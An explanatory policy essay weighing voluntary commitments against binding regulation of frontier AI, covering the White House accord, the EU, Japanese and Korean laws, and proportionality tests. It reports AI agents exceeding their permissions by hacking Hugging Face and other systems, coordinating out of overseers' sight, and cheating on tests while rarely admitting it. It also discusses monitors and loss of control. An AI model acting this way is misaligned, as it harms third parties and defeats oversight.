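# Guidelines or Binding Regulation: How Governments Should Respond to the Risks of Advanced AI

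## The question and how it became pressing

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write computer code, answer a medical question and translate a contract. Increasingly, it also works as an agent, a system that is given a goal and takes its own steps towards it, such as running programs and using websites. Few firms can afford the computing power that frontier models need. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. UN News (2026) reported in July that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

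The dispute over how governments should respond to advanced AI concerns misuse, agents that act against their instructions, and loss of human control. Misuse, the most familiar of these, occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by having it break into a hospital's computers. An agent can also cause damage that nobody intended if it pursues its task by means its developers forbade. Researchers call this misalignment, and it is common in tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* Some looked up answers online when the rules prohibited it, and the models rarely admitted to cheating afterwards.

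In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess AI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as the case where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. On that definition, a misbehaving agent has escaped control only if nobody can reliably switch it off.

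### Two questions in one

"Guidelines or regulation?" sounds like a single choice, but it runs two together. One is about legal form. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep, while a binding rule is a duty set by law that an authority or court can enforce. The other is about how strong a measure should be and how early it should come. A company can promise something drastic, and a law can ask for little more than a form. All four combinations exist:

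| | Measured | Strong and fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Ethical guidelines and governance frameworks for AI | OpenAI's halts to training in summer and autumn 2026 |
| **Binding** | The European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents | Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT; the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act |

More than 40 frameworks and guidelines already exist around the world, though UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN panel's work from the UN's information centre for western Europe, describes them as fragmented and rarely tested. EU law imposes a modest duty on companies to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" and say what they did about them. The law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If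 We’re Lucky* (2026) argues that the duty covered the biggest incident of 2026 but may miss later ones.

Binding measures can also be abrupt. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks. The Kill Switch Act, which has not become law, would go much further. It would let the US Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

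The two questions should be kept separate because people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about the other. If a ban on large models would give a rival country the lead, that is a reason to oppose bans, but not to oppose a reporting duty. Similarly, a company breaking a promise is a reason to make the promise enforceable, but it doesn't show that the government should license every model. A government's response can also be fast without being strong. The White House obtained promises from AI companies in July 2023, only four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which is quick by the standards of government, but the companies did not promise to slow down.

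### From 2023 to December 2026

Those promises are a convenient starting point. The main steps since then have alternated between the voluntary and the binding:

- July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise the White House that they will test their models for dangers before release.
- November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union, with the United States and China among them, sign a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It creates no duties.
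- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models begin a year later.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes a 2023 order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.
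- September 2025: California enacts a law on transparency and incident reporting for frontier developers.
- July 2026: The UN panel warns in its first report that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Three weeks later OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into another company.
- August 2026: The EU's AI Office gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI announces its first pause in training.
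- September 2026: The United States and China agree to share information on AI dangers. OpenAI pauses training again.
- October 2026: OpenAI resumes training, and the European Commission says that its AI Office has begun enforcement.
- December 2026: The Kill Switch Act is still only a bill.

By mid-2026 the case for acting quickly rested largely on forecasts and laboratory tests. At the launch of the panel's report, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. That same month, both sides got a real event to argue about.

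### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The fullest account is OpenAI's own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently.

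The trouble started weeks earlier, in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release. For many of their tasks, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But on 12 May one agent left a note for others on an internal service that they all used to install software. Over the following weeks the agents came to use the service as an unofficial message board, and on 26 May one found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not understand their significance. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and testing resumed.

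By 8 July the agents had a new board and were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model OpenAI had tried, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Few agents gave up. They looked for the answers elsewhere, and on 10 July one found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the web.

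Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They divided up the work and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, copied some private test data into a public dataset. From 13 July the agents also turned back towards OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face found no sign that an unauthorised software change had reached users.

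The agents were cheating on a test. Most already had the hidden answer but misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, so days of intrusion earned them no extra score. Some agents refused to take part, and one of them reasoned that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Another agent recognised that it should not attack real systems and stopped. When a different agent then posted "GO" on the board, the first agent treated that as authorisation and carried on.

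Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents had begun running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). The company had a monitoring system that reads its agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have warned its security team more than a day before the breach.

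### A lapse in security or a fault in the models

That admission could mean that one company skipped precautions it already had, in which case ordinary security duties and liability would address much of the problem. It could also mean that current training produces agents that will look for a way around whatever precautions they meet.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepted part of each view. In its September 2026 brief, the panel said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected. Its graver concern was that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three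 had now occurred together in a real system.

On its page about the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. The panel presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider, and did not recommend any policy.

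Even so, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise this emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so set aside established rules of corporate liability. They have a point about this case, since OpenAI had working monitors and left them off. The wider pattern is harder to explain as a failure of corporate oversight. The British institute saw cheating in every frontier model it tested, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations the same summer.

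### What the company and governments did next

OpenAI restricted access to the research model and immediately stopped some of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was paused for longer. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, they are expected to halt the activity.

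The break-in was only part of the reason OpenAI paused training. The company had also concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking, and its safety policy committed it to pausing in that case. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No law required the pause, and an official told Axios that OpenAI's notice to the White House about the delay to Astra's release was also voluntary (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

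The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which had entered systems including an Australian Medicare portal.

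Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress had proposed bills for a Kill Switch Act and, separately, compulsory security audits by accredited auditors (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, who had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release, said the incident showed why such testing was needed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, took a milder position, saying that the government's existing testing body needed adequate resources (Whitford, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, 2026). Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon).

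The European Union already had a law, the AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about that summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

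## What makes a measure voluntary or binding

Lawyers distinguish soft law from hard law, which consists of binding rules. Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations but carry no legal penalties of their own. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives two examples: Microsoft's principles for responsible AI and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Governments and companies can draft such documents quickly, and a firm that helped write a code is less likely to fight it, but a firm that ignores the code risks little more than its reputation.

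Many measures are soft in one respect and hard in another. Japan has an AI law with no penalties. In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic into taking two models offline, although it had no AI law to enforce. Five questions place a measure more exactly:

- Is there a legal duty? If so, a company that ignores the measure breaks the law, even if nothing happens next.
- Who wrote it? Companies know their own systems best, but they also tend to promise what they already do.
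- Who checks it? This may be the company itself, an auditor it pays, a public authority or nobody.
- Is there a penalty? A fine matters only if the company would notice it and the authority is willing to impose it.
- Can anyone stop a release? Most laws punish harm afterwards, but a few let an authority keep a product off the market.

The table puts these questions to eight instruments, roughly from the softest to the hardest.

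| Instrument | Legal duty? | Who wrote it? | Who checks? | Penalty? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019) | No | Governments | Governments review their own progress | None | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | No | The companies and the White House | Company staff, an auditor the company hires, its board | None | Only the company |
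| US review of unreleased models (from June 2026) | No | Federal agencies, with developers | Federal agencies | None | No |
| Japan's AI law (2025) | Yes, to cooperate | Parliament | The government can investigate and advise | None | No |
| South Korea's AI law (in force January 2026) | Yes | Parliament | The science ministry | Small fines, on hold for at least a year | The ministry can order a firm to end a violation |
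| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | EU legislators | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| US export controls on a model (June 2026) | Yes | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Fines and prison | Yes, in effect |
| Licensing, as with new medicines | Yes | Legislators and a regulator | The regulator | Fines or loss of the licence | Yes, before release |

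Legal duties and government examination of models do not always go together. Under the American review, government experts examine a model before release, but no company has to submit one. Japanese companies have a legal duty, but no official examines their unreleased models. Which of the two is more "binding" depends on what the measure is meant to do.

### Testing by agreement

The United States is the hardest country to classify. The Trump administration revoked Joe Biden's order on safety tests in January 2025 and later turned the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a shift in focus from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

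The administration also tried to keep the states from filling the gap with their own laws. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 a White House policy framework proposed preemption, meaning that national law would override state law, but no new regulator. The framework was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

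Testing therefore depended on agreements. NIST had earlier secured access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release, and the government made further testing agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not make results public or include every frontier company. CAISI is also small. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants compulsory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little.

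On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a review of unreleased models that works in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
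2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into that group.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Under the order, every step for the developer is optional. But the order binds federal agencies, which had 30 or 60 days to carry out most of their tasks, and it instructs the Department of Homeland Security to issue compulsory directives on defending civilian government systems. It gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

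The review also considers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the problem. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some in industry thought the order was a sensible first attempt, while other people called it toothless.

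The agencies had until 1 August to design the details. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about that. Even people who generally dislike regulation objected. In *Cato's Londoño*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the framework raised more questions than it answered. The smaller companies had good reason to complain, because soft law works mainly by putting a company's reputation at stake, and that requires the public to know what the company agreed to.

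### Is this licensing in practice?

By August the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Within days the administration directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department issued the directive after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official gave another reason, saying that the company's response to the officials' concerns had damaged the government's trust in it (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

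The legal tool was export control, an old branch of law that governments use for goods such as missile parts and advanced chips. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. AI companies rarely know their users' nationality, which is probably why a rule about foreigners ended access for everyone.

Together, the shutdown and the voluntary review begin to resemble licensing, a system in which a model may not be built or released without government approval. Companies now know that officials can shut down a model after release, so it is prudent to submit a model for review and wait until officials seem satisfied.

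The order's clause on licensing is also weaker than a ban. It provides only that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A separate clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless reads the order as forbidding any mandatory licence.

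Still, the claim goes too far, because one shutdown is weak evidence for a whole system of permission. A company that hears nothing from the government has to wait under licensing, but it can go ahead under the American arrangement, as Anthropic did in June. Officials then had to find a legal ground and act against particular models. There was also little sign of a government veto when OpenAI delayed its Astra model that summer, since the company was following its own safety policy and told the White House voluntarily.

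The United States has something closer to a voluntary review backed by an emergency stop. In one way, this may be worse for companies than a licence. A licensing law would normally come with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, whereas US law exempts export-control decisions from much of the court review that agencies ordinarily face. A better test of the claim would be how officials responded if a company refused the August review and released a covered model anyway.

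### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some reports call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the title on the text itself. Those who signed for their companies were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

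The text is barely a page long. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
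2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks manage risk in much the same way, but they also answer to a public supervisor, and the accord has none. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

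The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the six companies through a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took on xAI's commitments.

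The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company will either have an auditor in January or not. They do not determine what the auditor must examine, and Stan notes that the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

Supporters can point out that the accord arrived ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, much faster than most legislation. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to the stage at which the break-in happened, and it explicitly addresses unauthorised hacking. Because the main American rivals signed together, each has less reason to fear that caution will let the others get ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londoño strongly criticised the secret framework in August, but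 *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the published accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

Two signatories were more modest about the commitments. Amodei told reporters they were only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

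Critics focus on who controls the checking. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball).

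The text of the four commitments supports Wheeler and Görgen, since a company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the findings to itself without breaking any of them. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign. Pascal's "only" is harder to defend, because an outside auditor with good access could find a fault like OpenAI's unmonitored tests whether or not a law required the audit.

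Whether the accord is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, called agreement in Congress "elusive". The accord is an improvement if the realistic alternative this year was nothing, but if it relieves the pressure on Congress to act, it could leave the country with weaker rules than it would otherwise have had. The Federation of American Scientists had raised this concern a few weeks earlier, warning that soft law was never meant to be permanent.

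### Two laws with little force behind them

A law can constrain companies less in practice than a voluntary commitment. Japan's parliament passed its law on promoting AI in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law obliges companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights or interests, the government can investigate, then offer guidance and advice. The law sets no fines and gives no official the power to block a model.

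Japanese ministries have long steered industries through informal advice, which firms tend to follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. But a company may lawfully refuse the advice, and Japan's administrative procedure law forbids officials from punishing it for refusing. A developer in California with few staff in Tokyo also has little reason to worry about a ministry's goodwill. Japan's laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply to AI.

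South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce the risks, and large foreign firms must have a representative in the country. The science ministry can investigate violations and order companies to end them.

The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so in December 2026 the duties are in force but companies do not yet face fines. The end of the grace period will have a limited effect, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is less than a frontier company spends on computing in minutes. A firm that ignores an order to end a violation faces the same maximum.

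The White House accord imposes no legal duty, but its terms are more demanding than those of these laws. Neither country requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. However, a future Korean government could raise the fines with a short amendment, because the ministry, the duties and the power to investigate are already in place. The American government would have to establish all of these first.

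### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can acquire legal force without a new AI law, most directly through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies for deceptive practices, which include telling customers something important that is not true. If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the false claim may be illegal even though no law required the audit.

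The Facebook case shows that this route is powerful but slow. The FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading users. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The FTC needed the first case before it could seek a penalty in the second, and the seven years between them is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

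Vague wording is another obstacle. A regulator can prove that an auditor does not exist, but would struggle to prove that a company's controls are not "robust" or that it broke a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting. The December deadlines, where they are specific, therefore helped the accord legally as well as practically. It is unclear whether the current government would use them. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC. State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer laws without his permission.

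Contracts are a second way to make a measure binding. A hospital that buys an AI system can require the developer to report incidents within a day and let an outsider inspect its controls. If the developer doesn't comply, the hospital can sue or stop paying. But a contract binds only the parties who signed it, and a small customer can rarely dictate terms to OpenAI.

Governments are much larger customers. Three days after his June order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, any system the security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials can write such requirements into contracts and refuse to buy from a company that does not meet them. Governments can use this procurement power without creating a new regulator, and it can be strong when a contract is valuable. But it does not affect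 a company that does not want the business, and officials may care more about whether a model suits their purposes than about whether it is safe for everyone else.

Courts can also give promises some weight. In an American negligence case, a judge or jury asks whether a company took reasonable care, and common practice in the industry is evidence of what is reasonable. If six leading developers have outside auditors, a seventh that has an accident may have to explain why it had none. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege it violated a California law on computer access and reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

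Legislators can also attach legal effects to a document that companies wrote or helped to write. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the European Union lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice.

### An industry that regulates itself

The accord's regular meetings on standards could grow into a self-regulatory organisation, a more formal body that an industry funds and largely runs to write and enforce rules for its members. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the profession. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

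An equivalent body for frontier AI would need staff who could examine unreleased models, and rules specific enough for an inspector to tell when a company had broken them. Its members would fund it, which could ease the problem of CAISI's small budget, and it could offer higher salaries than a government can. It could also revise a test within weeks. Third Way mentions a related possibility, that independent verification organisations would vet models before release in place of CAISI.

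The nuclear industry is perhaps a closer parallel. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a selfish reason, since another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. AI companies may come to feel the same way about a catastrophe caused by a rival's model. But the institute works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, and its members do not compete for customers as fiercely as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

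An association of competitors creates its own risks. Large companies could write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is a particular concern after the closed meeting in August. Members that agreed to slow down together might also violate antitrust laws against restricting competition. And a company that disliked a ruling could leave unless a law made membership a condition of doing business, as one does for FINRA but not for the accord.

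## What makes a response proportionate

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government promised "proportionate" regulation of AI, and at first it proposed no new law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for proportionate regulation. But it wanted an AI Act with outright bans, prior approval for high-risk systems and a new regulator, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Politicians can call almost any policy proportionate, but lawyers use the word for a test with fixed steps, which a strict rule can pass.

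### The legal test

Judges use proportionality to decide whether a government has gone too far in restricting people's freedom or property. German courts developed the idea in the nineteenth century to restrain the police, and it later spread to EU and human-rights law. British courts usually take their version from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about an Iranian bank. The Treasury had shut the bank out of Britain's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme. The test has four steps:

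1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose important enough to justify restricting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: would a less restrictive measure do the job about as well?
4. Balance: does the harm to the people it restricts outweigh the good it is likely to do?

A measure has to pass all four. The Treasury had a legitimate aim, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lost because most of the judges saw no good reason to single out one bank when others posed the same risk. A law that made only OpenAI submit its models for testing could fail for the same reason.

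Courts vary in how strictly they apply the test. The EU's Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion on complicated policy and intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". In *Fedesa* (1990), it upheld a European ban on giving growth hormones to farm animals, although the companies challenging the ban disputed the science behind it.

Proportionality mainly stops governments from doing too much, but governments can also violate European human-rights law by doing too little. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. A methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had buried nearby homes two years after an expert report warned officials of the danger.

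### Three things people confuse with it

When ministers or companies call for proportionate rules, they usually mean light ones. The legal test gives this reading some support, since under its necessity step governments should choose the less restrictive of two measures, but only when both work about as well. A guideline that every company ignores fails the suitability step, however light it is, because it achieves nothing.

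"Risk-based" regulation puts stricter duties on more dangerous activities, as the EU AI Act does with its tiers. It helps legislators decide where the heaviest duties should go, but not how heavy they should be. A law that correctly classed AI in hospitals as high-risk would still be disproportionate if it required a thousand pages of paperwork that made no patient safer. Conversely, few people think it excessive to require seat belts in every new car, even though the rule makes no distinction between safe and dangerous drivers.

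Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, usually in money, and favours the option with the largest surplus, without giving rights special protection. If the police searched every home in a city, they might recover stolen goods worth more than the searches cost, but no European court would allow this. Courts don't require a government to choose the best option, as cost-benefit analysis does, only one that isn't excessive. Judges can also weigh harms that nobody has priced, which is useful for a new technology but leaves a lot to their judgement.

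### Compulsory testing, step by step

Suppose a law requires developers of the most capable models to give each new one to a public institute 30 days before release. The institute tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether it tries to evade human control. The developer must respond to the findings in writing. The institute cannot block the release, because that power would turn the scheme into licensing.

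Preventing mass casualties is easily an important enough aim. Critics can object that "AI safety" can be stretched to cover almost anything, and that officials who start by testing for pathogen risks may end up examining a model's politics. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, and the first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk. Lawmakers can largely answer the critics' objection by naming, in the testing law, the dangers that the institute may test for.

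Suitability is harder to show. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that all of that summer's widely reported incidents arose in testing or development. A check 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. One of the incidents happened at Britain's AI Security Institute, during a test in which the institute deliberately gave an agent internet access. Compulsory testing would send more models through laboratories like that one. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

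However, the law only has to help, and tests do reveal dangerous abilities. The institute found that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A developer that finds such abilities in its own model can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. The measure therefore helps keep dangerous models from the public, but it doesn't help contain agents during training. The business committee seems right to treat training and internal use as a separate gap.

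At the necessity step, opponents can cite the minister, Narayan, who said that existing good security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, a government could enforce ordinary security rules without restricting releases. This is a good argument about escaping agents, but those rules wouldn't stop a released model from giving a customer instructions for making a pathogen, even if the model stayed secure on its developer's servers.

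Voluntary testing is a more serious alternative. The AI Security Institute already tests the latest models by agreement, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If every developer cooperated on time, a legal requirement would add little and would fail at this step. But that access looks fragile because the government has to negotiate for it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a second statement to Parliament, Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to unreleased models. The business committee also points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

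The necessity step also affects how legislators should write the law. They could exempt models well behind the frontier, limit the wait to 30 days, and accept results from a trusted foreign institute so that no company has to take the same test twice.

The remaining question is whether the benefits justify the burdens. Under a testing law, developers would pay for staff and computing power, show outsiders some of their secrets and wait a month to sell their product, so their customers would wait too. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has particular reason to worry about this because it depends on foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction.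 But Britain had no law specifically on frontier models, so a testing law cannot explain its 7%, and the four-point gap with the EU is at best a rough hint of what stricter rules might add.

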